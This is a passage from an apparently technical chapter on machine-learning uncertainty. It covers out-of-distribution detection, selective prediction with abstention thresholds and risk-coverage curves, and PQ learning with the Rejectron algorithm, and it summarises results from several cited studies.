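H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and E is an average over the plausible parameters. The left side is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions, which is the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information between the prediction and the parameters, is the epistemic part. It is high when each network makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ.

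In the earlier ensemble of ten networks, half were 95% confident in the label "pedestrian" and half in "post". Their average, 50% for each label, has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Each network alone has an uncertainty of 0.29 bits, so the remaining 0.71 bits are epistemic. If all ten networks had assigned 50% to each label, the epistemic part would have been zero but the average would have been the same, so the average confidence alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

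### The case that these methods answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the failures have a common cause. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution, but most methods measure whether its features are unusual or its label is uncertain. They argue that better formulas for measuring these cannot fix the mismatch.

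A network trained to separate cats from dogs needs to learn only the features that distinguish them. Nothing in its training rewards learning what an airplane is. If an airplane happens to have some feature that counts strongly towards "cat", the network can label it a cat with high confidence, even though it looks like neither animal.

A network can compute the same features for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated unfamiliar from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

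To estimate how much error no detection formula could remove, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. No real detector has that advantage. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on a difficult set of new classes stayed below 0.95. Li and colleagues call the remaining 5% or more irreducible error, though a more flexible oracle might reduce it. This is the share of pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar input, that the oracle ranked in the wrong order, not the share of unfamiliar inputs it missed. The practical detectors did worse than the oracle.

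Even when a model's features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, someone has to know which features matter. Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 points of AUROC on average by keeping only the most useful directions in feature space, but they used the unfamiliar pictures to find those directions. The directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so engineers cannot choose them in advance for unfamiliar inputs in general.

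Scores based on the output also have these problems, and they measure uncertainty about the label, which is different from uncertainty about where the input came from. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures show several objects and could correctly receive several labels. Models are rightly unsure how to label these pictures even though they are like the training data, and output scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Output scores also failed in the opposite way, because ImageNet models classified close-up photographs of striped textures about as confidently as ImageNet pictures.

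Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, the maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar pictures when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The energy score and two other output scores also missed more than 60%, so a system that abstained only on flagged pictures would still classify most of those it should decline.

Li and colleagues apply the argument to epistemic uncertainty too. With unlimited familiar data, the plausible parameters narrow to a single set and the mutual information falls to zero, even though the model could still encounter unfamiliar inputs such as airplanes. In a small experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew. This part of the argument does not always hold, because more data does not always determine every parameter. In the study of Bayesian averaging by Izmailov and colleagues, the corner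 pixels are always black, so some parameters stay undetermined however many pictures engineers collect. Uncertainty about such parameters can therefore persist, though how much depends on the prior.

Generative models at least describe the inputs, but only the familiar ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly centres the familiar data far below zero reaches 0.92, because it always rates the higher of two values as more unusual.

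Some researchers therefore test for typicality, which means having the properties that nearly all random draws share, instead of high density. This test would catch the list of 3,072 zeros if the chosen property is distance from the centre, but not if it is the average of the numbers, which is normal for that list. Li and colleagues conclude that choosing a property again requires deciding which differences should count.

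### Training on known outliers

If familiar data cannot define what is unfamiliar, engineers can provide examples. In outlier exposure, they train the classifier on a second collection of pictures and penalise it for being confident about them:

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

The first term is the ordinary training loss ℓ on familiar pictures x with labels y. In the second, x′ is an outlier and u gives every label the same probability. The number α sets how much the outliers count. Hein and colleagues used random noise as the outliers and searched for the variations of each noise image that the model classified most confidently. Training on these variations greatly lowered confidence on noise and lowered it on unrelated photographs too, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

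When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a large set of other photographs as outliers, it became better at detecting most kinds of new class, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10 points, because the training had lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of pictures, including many that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

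Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much training on known outliers still helps when the test outliers come from a different dataset. For each outlier dataset, they fitted two detectors of the same kind and scored both on the same test pictures. One learned from other pictures in that dataset, and the other only from the remaining outlier datasets. The table gives the average AUROC.

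| What they fitted to outliers | ImageNet, known dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, known dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, on a standard validation set | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| A linear function of all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain from the linear detector disappeared when it was tested on a new kind of outlier. On CIFAR-100, the whole gain disappeared, and the fitted detector did worse than one that had used no outliers. The usual check, which tests on new images from the same outlier dataset, would not have revealed any of this. Lee and Kang found no such inflation from the common practice of tuning a single constant on a designated validation set.

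Their explanation is geometric. Let Δ be the displacement in feature space from the average familiar input to the average of a new outlier dataset, and θ the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the datasets used for fitting. A linear detector then loses

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

of the separation it could have achieved had it been fitted to the new dataset. If the new outliers lie in the same direction as the old ones, it loses nothing, and if they lie at right angles, it loses everything. For detectors that could use the identity of nearby classes, the cosine averaged 0.418 on ImageNet models. For detectors that used only class-blind summaries, such as the distance to the nearest class whichever it was, the average was 0.910. Detectors that could not learn which classes the known outliers resembled therefore lost less when the outliers changed, though this did not always make them the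 better detectors of new ones.

Known outliers are still useful when the kinds of unfamiliar input are predictable. A factory camera that sees only a few kinds of foreign object does not need a general novelty detector. The loss of accuracy may also depend on the method and the task. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared six methods on photographs of plant diseases and found that fine-tuning the network for the energy score detected unfamiliar pictures best while preserving accuracy on familiar ones. That is encouraging for a specialised field, but the damage that Li and colleagues measured was greatest on shifted pictures, and good accuracy on familiar pictures does not show that a network will be accurate on shifted ones.

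### What familiar data can determine

Fang and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could learn OOD detection from familiar data alone. They call the task learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest error possible for a detector of its type. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

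Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data is allowed. The two may overlap, so the same input could come from either. Whether to flag it then depends on how often it occurs in each, and the training data contain no information about the unfamiliar data. Fang and colleagues proved this for both the error rate and AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds, so choosing a better threshold would not solve the problem.

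Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the training examples may not be enough to tell them apart. Suppose all familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the training examples leave a small gap around 0.5. The gap could be an accident, with familiar numbers occurring there too, or it could be where the unfamiliar numbers lie. The training examples are the same in both cases, so however the detector classifies numbers in the gap, it will be wrong in one of them.

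For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that the task without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are 256 to the power of 3,072 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so the result is little help in practice. They also identify more favourable cases, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector in practice.

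Experiments outside image classification fit that conclusion. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly while an AI agent controlled a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. The best detector for a stuck actuator estimated how common the lander's current state was. A different detector was best for changes in the simulated physics, but it took time to flag them.

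Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the definition of learnability is stricter than necessary in practice. The definition requires uniform learnability, meaning that one number of training examples, fixed in advance, is enough for every permitted pair of distributions. Under non-uniform learnability, the number may depend on the distributions. The algorithm collects examples until it can stop with the required accuracy, which is certain to happen eventually, but nobody can say beforehand when.

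This change makes several cases learnable. If unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a known distance τ from familiar ones, the detector can accept everything within τ of any training example without ever accepting an unfamiliar input. As examples accumulate, it accepts more of the familiar data. If the familiar data also fit within a region of known size, a fixed number of examples is enough and the task becomes uniformly learnable. Similar results hold when the probability densities cannot change too abruptly, which keeps most familiar and unfamiliar data apart even without a fixed gap.

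But Garov and Chaudhuri strengthen the negative result. If we assume only that familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, the task is not learnable even in the weaker sense. When a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). With 10% unfamiliar inputs, that limit is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that accepts everything.

The positive results explain how practical detectors can work well, since real outliers often lie at some distance from the familiar inputs. But these results still require an assumption about data that nobody has collected. The value of τ depends on the unfamiliar inputs as much as the familiar ones, so the training set cannot confirm it. The number of examples needed can also be enormous, because in a space of d dimensions, halving τ can multiply the number of zones needed by 2^d.

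### Wide pretraining

A more promising approach is to start from a network that has learned far more than its task requires. The cat-and-dog classifier doesn't represent the features that distinguish an airplane, but a model pretrained on a huge variety of pictures probably does. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. In their tests on difficult new classes, the maximum softmax probability missed 83% of unfamiliar pictures with a small network trained only on ImageNet and 56% with the largest pretrained network.

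The improvement is larger for detectors that use features. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used unmodified pretrained models and fitted a Mahalanobis detector to unlabelled familiar data, with one overall average in place of the class averages. They used 200 ImageNet classes as familiar data and two collections of similar-looking pictures from other classes as outliers. Between the smallest and largest of the three DINOv3 image models they tested, AUROC rose from 0.714 to 0.865 on one collection and from 0.700 to 0.908 on the other. With the language model Qwen3, the same method detected requests outside a digital assistant's range with an AUROC of 0.856 at 0.6 billion parameters and 0.903 at 4 billion.

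Barkley and colleagues also tried a much more elaborate detector. The two detectors differed by 0.093 on average with the small image model, but by only 0.005 with the large one. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that the formula matters less than what the features contain. It weakens the rest of their argument, because the features of large models evidently contain much of the information that detection needs, and a simple distance can find it without any examples of outliers.

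On the bell-curve assumption, AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.908 still correspond to miss rates of about 53% and 41%. Part of the gain may also come from the model's earlier training on similar pictures. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply when the pretraining data included the collection the outliers came from, while accuracy on familiar pictures hardly changed. Users still benefit, since the detector only has to recognise what lies outside the task. But the gain is weaker evidence that the detector would catch inputs that are also new to the pretrained model.

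### Detecting a shift or withstanding it

All of this applies mainly to semantic shift, where none of the answers the system can give is right. Under covariate shift, detection can conflict directly with robustness. Engineers make a classifier robust to darkness by training it to give the same output for a street scene by day and by night. If they succeed completely, the output doesn't depend on the lighting, and any score computed from it will distinguish night from day no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Li and colleagues point out that standard network designs and training methods are intended to produce this kind of invariance.

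The conflict is unavoidable only for scores computed from the network's output. The network's features may still encode that a scene is dark even if its final layer doesn't use that information, and a separate light sensor avoids the problem altogether. But the system then needs a rule for responding to the warning. If the classifier labels 90% of night pictures correctly and the system abstains on all of them, it loses nine correct answers for every error it prevents.

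The same difficulty affects how researchers count misses. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and reported that a detector based on its output scores missed at least 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. The captions were a new source, but the task and its three possible answers were the same as in training. The model may have judged many of the "missed" pairs correctly, and flagging those would only have made the system less useful.

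## Answering only when confident

A system that rejects unfamiliar inputs discards some correct answers and still makes mistakes on inputs that look ordinary. Selective prediction instead aims to filter out mistakes, whatever their cause, by answering only when a confidence score passes a threshold.

### Coverage and risk

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those it answers. If s(x) is the confidence score and τ the threshold, then

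coverage(τ) = P(s(x) ≥ τ)

selective risk(τ) = P(answer is wrong | s(x) ≥ τ)

Suppose a system gives ten answers. From most to least confident they are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Lowering the threshold lets through more of them:

| Answers given | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
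| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The last column shows the results for a perfect score, which would rank all seven right answers first. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

The curve depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so halving every score and threshold would leave it unchanged. It therefore tests the signal premise, but not whether anyone could have chosen the right threshold in advance.

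### Chow's rule

Where the threshold should lie depends on what errors and abstentions cost. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, presents the classic answer, which C. K. Chow published in 1957. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer 1 and an abstention c. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected cost of answering is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

Abstaining incurs a loss of c whatever the answer would have been. Answering therefore has the lower expected loss when 1 − p < c, that is, when p > 1 − c. Choosing the option with the lower expected loss in every case also minimizes the total expected loss.

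If the penalty is 1 for an error and c = 0.1 for abstaining, the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 90%. At 95%, the average penalty for answering is 0.05, which is lower than the penalty for abstaining. At 85%, it rises to 0.15, so abstaining is better.

The rule depends on the true probability that an answer is right, but a system has only its confidence score. In the bacteria test described earlier, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. Even at 65%, answering would carry an average penalty of 0.35, compared with 0.10 for abstaining, so the system would have done better to abstain every time it was this confident.

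Underconfidence does less harm. Abstaining on a case the system was certain to get right adds an unnecessary loss of 0.10, compared with 0.90 for answering a case it was certain to get wrong. This is a reason to prefer underconfidence when the penalty for abstaining, c, is small, though the advantage shrinks as c rises. Chow also gives every error the same penalty, whereas Rabanser notes that a missed disease usually does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up test. A single penalty may therefore put the threshold in the wrong place.

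### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

Many of the scores used for selective prediction come from OOD detection, as *Know When to Abstain* (2025) points out, but the two tasks have different targets. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears and receives a picture of an ape from a breed absent from its training data. The classifier may well label the picture correctly, in which case it has no reason to abstain. It may also mislabel a blurred picture of a familiar breed, yet a detector scores better on the usual tests of OOD detection if it accepts that picture, because the picture comes from the training distribution.

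In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model built on BERT, an early language model, to answer questions from SQuAD, a collection in which each answer is a phrase from a given Wikipedia passage. They then tested it on sets of 8,000 questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, which included trivia questions and questions about news articles. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and, on average, 39% of the others.

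A perfect novelty detector would accept only the SQuAD questions, which are half the mixture, giving 50% coverage at 81% accuracy. It would accept all the model's errors on SQuAD and reject all its correct answers to the other questions. A perfect error detector could reach 75% coverage at 80% accuracy. The model was right on about 60% of the mixture, so the detector could accept all of those answers and add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of those accepted.

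### Learning from other foreign data

The real methods fell well short of that. Kamath and colleagues compared the model's own top probability with a calibrator, a small second model that predicts whether the first one's answer is right. The calibrator used the first model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained it on SQuAD questions mixed with questions from one foreign collection, tested it on a different foreign collection, and averaged the results over all 20 pairings.

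| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, after also training the model on foreign questions | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and foreign questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect error detector | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The model's own probability did slightly worse than a perfect novelty detector would have, and the calibrator did better. At 80% accuracy, more than two thirds of the calibrator's gain came from using more information than the top probability, which required no foreign data. The foreign questions added the remaining 2.4 points.

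Training the calibrator on some questions from outside SQuAD helped because the same probability corresponded to different accuracy in different collections. When the model assigned its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD has no examples of the second case. With some outside questions, it can learn which signs go with the lower accuracy, and a few of those signs carry over to other collections. One was passage length, which varies greatly between collections. Without it, coverage fell from 56.1% to 51.7%.

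The benefit was larger when the two foreign collections were similar. It was largest between two that both used web page snippets as passages, and no collection improved results much on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. This fits what Lee and Kang found for known outliers in images, except that here the foreign data improved on the model's own probability in every pairing.

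Kamath and colleagues also tested whether data from outside the training distribution is better used to retrain the question-answering model or to train a calibrator that decides when to decline a question. Training the calibrator worked better when this data came from a different distribution than the test data. When it came from the same dataset as the test data, retraining the model worked better, with an AURC of 0.164 against 0.179 for the calibrator.

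The methods did poorly at a related task, deciding whether to answer a question or declare it unanswerable. The test used a later version of SQuAD that includes questions whose passages do not contain the answer. The calibrator scored 54.0% and the model's own probability 53.1%, while always giving the more common verdict would have scored 48.9%. The unanswerable questions look just like the familiar ones, so neither novelty nor low confidence identifies them.

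### Simple scores across many kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on images. They took methods developed separately for spotting errors, detecting novelty and estimating uncertainty, and tested them on corrupted pictures, unseen varieties of known classes, tissue slides from another hospital and new classes. None consistently beat the simplest score, the classifier's top probability, taken either from one run or averaged over dropout runs.

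The table shows some of their results as AURC percentages, which are error rates averaged over all levels of coverage. "Small network" is a conventional image classifier, and "transformer" is a larger classifier pretrained on ImageNet. Figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the tests differ in difficulty.

| Test pictures | Small network, top probability | Transformer, top probability | Transformer, Mahalanobis distance |
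|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 7.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28.9% | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, unseen varieties of known classes | 23.0% | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 14.3% | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 with similar new classes | 31.2% | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 with house numbers | 53.3% | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance did better only on some of the tests with new classes. On unseen varieties of known classes, it more than doubled the average error. An animal of an unseen breed lies far from the training examples in feature space whether or not the classifier recognises it, so its distance is a poor guide to whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

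The differences between the first two columns are mostly larger than those between the last two. Changing the classifier usually helped more than changing the score, and Jaeger and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher accuracy. The transformer ranked its right answers above its wrong ones about as well as the small network did, but it made fewer errors. On wildlife photographs, however, the transformer did worse overall.

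The simple baselines can do badly too. Averaging over dropout runs helped the small network on most tests of covariate shift. With the transformer, it slightly lowered the average error on familiar slides but raised it from 6.3% to 30.4% on slides from another hospital, so a test on familiar data would have favoured the version that failed. The top probability was not always the best choice either. On the slides from the other hospital, a small network had an average error of 13.2% with a learned confidence score called ConfidNet, against 14.3% with the top probability.

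ConfidNet also shows how a measure of error detection can mislead. On CIFAR-100, it was better than dropout averaging at ranking its classifier's right answers above the wrong ones. But dropout had made its own classifier more accurate, and when Jaeger and colleagues counted both effects, dropout let through fewer errors. A method can even improve its ranking score by causing the classifier to make more mistakes that are easy to spot.

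Simple scores have a poor reputation partly because of rounding. When a classifier is very confident, a computer may round its top probability to exactly 1, which creates ties between answers that should rank differently. With the transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the pictures at the usual 32-bit precision. Storing the probabilities in 64 bits raised the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers from 0.859 to 0.949, a larger gain than many new methods offer.

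The study also offers little evidence that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty helps in practice. Mutual information, which measures the epistemic part, was no better for new classes than the aleatoric part.

### Groups for which confidence misleads

An average over all cases can hide a group that abstention harms. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines five datasets in which classifiers rely on a shortcut. One contains chest X-rays of patients who may have fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, including those nobody has yet diagnosed or treated.

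As the classifier abstained more, its average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage (the share of examples it answered) from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. On photographs labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. Within that group, the classifier was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

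Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence when an answer is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the answers with margins near zero. Suppose two groups' margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the first centred on 1 and the second on −0.25. Without abstention, the classifier is right on 84% of the first group and 40% of the second. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 1, accuracy rises to 96% in the first group but falls to 32% in the second, because most of the second group's margins that far from zero are negative. Jones and colleagues proved that for bell curves, and a wider family of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold always increases accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and always reduces it in one that starts below.

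These experiments did not change the data between training and use, but they are directly relevant to distribution shift. If the system moves to a clinic where untreated patients are common, the small group for which its confidence is misleading becomes a large one, and the problem shows up in the average results.

Jones and colleagues remedied this by retraining the classifiers for robustness, minimising the error in the worst group instead of the average error. This brought the groups' accuracies closer together, and abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires someone to identify the groups and label them in the training data, so it does not protect a group that nobody thought of.

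### The distance from a perfect selector

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) analyses why real systems fall short of the perfect error detector. If a is the classifier's accuracy when it answers everything and k is the coverage, the best possible accuracy is 1 when k ≤ a and a/k when k > a. In the example of ten answers, a is 0.7. At 80% coverage, the best possible accuracy is therefore 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. The system reached 75%, which is 12.5 points lower.

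They prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five parts:

- *Noise*: some cases are ambiguous, so even the best classifier would sometimes be wrong about them.
- *Model limits*: the classifier makes errors that a more capable one would avoid.
- *Ranking*: the score places some answers that are likely to be wrong above others that are likely to be right.
- *Sampling*: a finite test set gives an imprecise estimate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples.
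- *Optimisation and shift*: training stops short of the best available model, and the data in use differ from the training data.

The parts overlap because a more capable model often also ranks its answers better, so the breakdown is more useful for finding possible remedies than for measuring exactly how much each part contributes.

Recalibration can do little to improve how the scores rank cases. A monotone recalibration changes the scores but keeps their order. If it turns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 into 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, a system that answers the top two cases still answers the same two. Recalibrating the scores under a fixed threshold is equivalent to moving the threshold on the original scores. This is useful to someone applying Chow's rule, but it does not change the risk-coverage curve.

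Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are three or more labels, because it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at a temperature of 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3, which reverses their order. They argue that such reversals are very rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument is not fully convincing, since the order can stay reversed at every temperature beyond the crossing. The experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration for three different networks but left the gap largely unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most.

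An ensemble can reorder answers because its members disagree more about some inputs than others. The calibrator for question answering could also reorder them because it combined the top probability with other information, such as passage length. It could rank an answer with a probability of 0.6 and a short passage above one with a probability of 0.7 and a long passage, which no monotone function of the probability alone can do.

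Engineers can check whether such reordering could help by training a second network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the features contain information that the confidence score leaves out. Rabanser and Papernot found little room for improvement on CIFAR-10 but much more on CIFAR-100 and on a dataset of car models, except with ensembles. The check uses labelled data of a familiar kind, so it cannot show whether the features will reveal errors after a shift.

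The theory provides only a limit for shift itself, based on how different the training and test data are as measured by a chosen class of functions. The gap widened under shift in experiments with corrupted images and with tissue slides from another hospital. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs.

Part of that widening comes from the drop in accuracy alone, however. If a score ranks answers at random, the average gap over all levels of coverage is −a ln a, where a is the classifier's accuracy. This is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%, although the score is equally useless in both cases. A wider gap under shift therefore means that abstention leaves more errors unfiltered, but the ranking may be no worse.

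### Ranking holds up better than thresholds

The question-answering experiment separates the signal premise from the transfer premise most clearly. When Kamath and colleagues tested on SQuAD alone, or only on questions from outside it, the model's own probability did almost as well as the calibrator. The calibrator's advantage appeared when they mixed the two. Within one kind of data, the model's probabilities still ranked answers about as well as the calibrator did, but the same probability corresponded to a different chance of being correct in the other kind.

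A fixed threshold does much worse. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.3, so that Chow's rule requires a 70% chance of being right. A user who knew only SQuAD would accept answers with a probability of 0.6, since about 80% of them are right on that dataset. On questions from outside SQuAD, only 45% of answers with that probability are right, so answering has an expected loss of 0.55, compared with 0.3 for abstaining.

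Under distribution shift, confidence thus remains better at separating right answers from wrong ones than a threshold chosen on familiar data is at keeping errors at the intended rate. There are exceptions, such as the groups for which confidence was misleading. This separation is also hard to use when familiar and unfamiliar cases arrive together, as in the earlier example of mixed day and night pictures.

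A user could instead fix the coverage, for example by accepting the most confident half of each new batch, without relying on the meaning of the scores. This requires no labels, but it gives up control of the error rate. On SearchQA, the hardest of the five foreign collections, the model answered 18% of the questions correctly. Even if the scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, only 36% of the accepted half would be right.

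## What can be guaranteed on data of an unknown kind

Neither a fixed threshold nor a fixed coverage controls the error rate when the data change. Better confidence scores might help, but theorists have separately studied what any method could guarantee on data not described in advance.

### Systems that must always answer

A classifier that is right on 99% of familiar pictures can have zero accuracy on new data, because the new data may consist entirely of pictures like the 1% it gets wrong. A spammer can cause this deliberately by finding one explicit picture that a filter accepts and sending many slight variations of it. It can also happen by accident. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that was trained on lung scans from before 2019 and may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19.

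The new data may also include blind spots, meaning inputs that never occur in the training data. Two rules can agree on every training example but give opposite answers in a blind spot. A system that must answer can follow only one of the rules, and it will be wrong if the other is correct.

The error rate on new data can be guaranteed to stay below a limit if the data are restricted. If no input is more than k times as common as before, the error rate can grow at most k-fold, so a rate of 1% can rise to at most 5% when k is 5. But this restriction excludes any kind of input that had no chance of appearing before. If the system can abstain, a guarantee is possible without the restriction. That guarantee has to limit needless abstentions as well as errors, since a system could avoid every error by always abstaining.

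### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call their version PQ learning, after the distribution P of the training inputs and the distribution Q of the new ones. A true rule f gives the correct answer, yes or no, for every input from either distribution. The system receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled examples from Q. It then produces a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

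P(x ∉ S) for x from P + P(x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)) for x from Q ≤ ε

The first term is the rejection rate on familiar data and the second is the rate of wrong answers on new data. The definition sets no limit on rejections of new data, because rejecting all of them may be the only safe choice. But the rejection rate on new data can exceed the rate on familiar data by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions:

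TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. Suppose all the training pictures were taken during the day. If 30% of the pictures in use were taken at night and the rest follow the same distribution as in training, the distance is 0.3. A system that rejects 2% of pictures from the training distribution then rejects at most 32% of the pictures in use.

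The error term counts wrong answers as a share of all new inputs, including the rejected ones. If a system rejects 95% of new inputs and gives wrong answers to 2% of all new inputs, it meets a 2% limit even though 40% of its answers are wrong. PQ learning therefore limits the total number of errors but not the selective risk.

A simple case shows how the guarantee is possible. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. If the training data contain both answers, the only uncertain regions are the two gaps between the outermost "yes" examples and the nearest "no" examples. A system that abstains on inputs in those gaps makes no errors.

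If every training example is a "no", the interval must lie in one of the gaps between neighbouring examples, but the training data do not determine which. The system can count the new examples in each gap, reject any gap that contains more than k of them, and answer "no" elsewhere. It makes at most k errors on the new examples, because the true interval lies either in a rejected gap or in one with at most k of them. Rejecting every gap would mean rejecting almost everything, including ordinary future inputs.

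### How Rejectron chooses what to reject

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of rules of limited complexity:

1. Fit an ordinary classifier h to the labelled training examples.
2. Search the class for a rival rule c that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted new examples as possible. At first, all of them count as accepted.
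3. If the disagreements make up more than a share ε of the new examples, reject every input on which h and c disagree, and repeat the search.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer with h on every input that remains.

The search maximises a score:

(share of new examples that are accepted and on which h and c disagree) − Λ × (share of training examples on which they disagree)

The weight Λ is n + 1, so a single disagreement on a training example carries a penalty of (n + 1)/n, which is more than a rival could gain by disagreeing on every new example. Finding the best rival takes only ordinary training on an artificial dataset, which contains n + 1 copies of each training example with h's label and one copy of each accepted new example with the opposite label.

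The true rule f is always one of the possible rivals, because it agrees with h on every training example. If h were wrong on accepted examples that made up more than a share ε of all the new examples, f would disagree with h on them and the algorithm could not stop. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the new examples, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and a standard statistical argument then shows that it will reject few other inputs from P.

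With the best choice of ε, errors and needless rejections are both of order √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. For intervals, d is 2, because an interval can contain both, either or neither of two points, but cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

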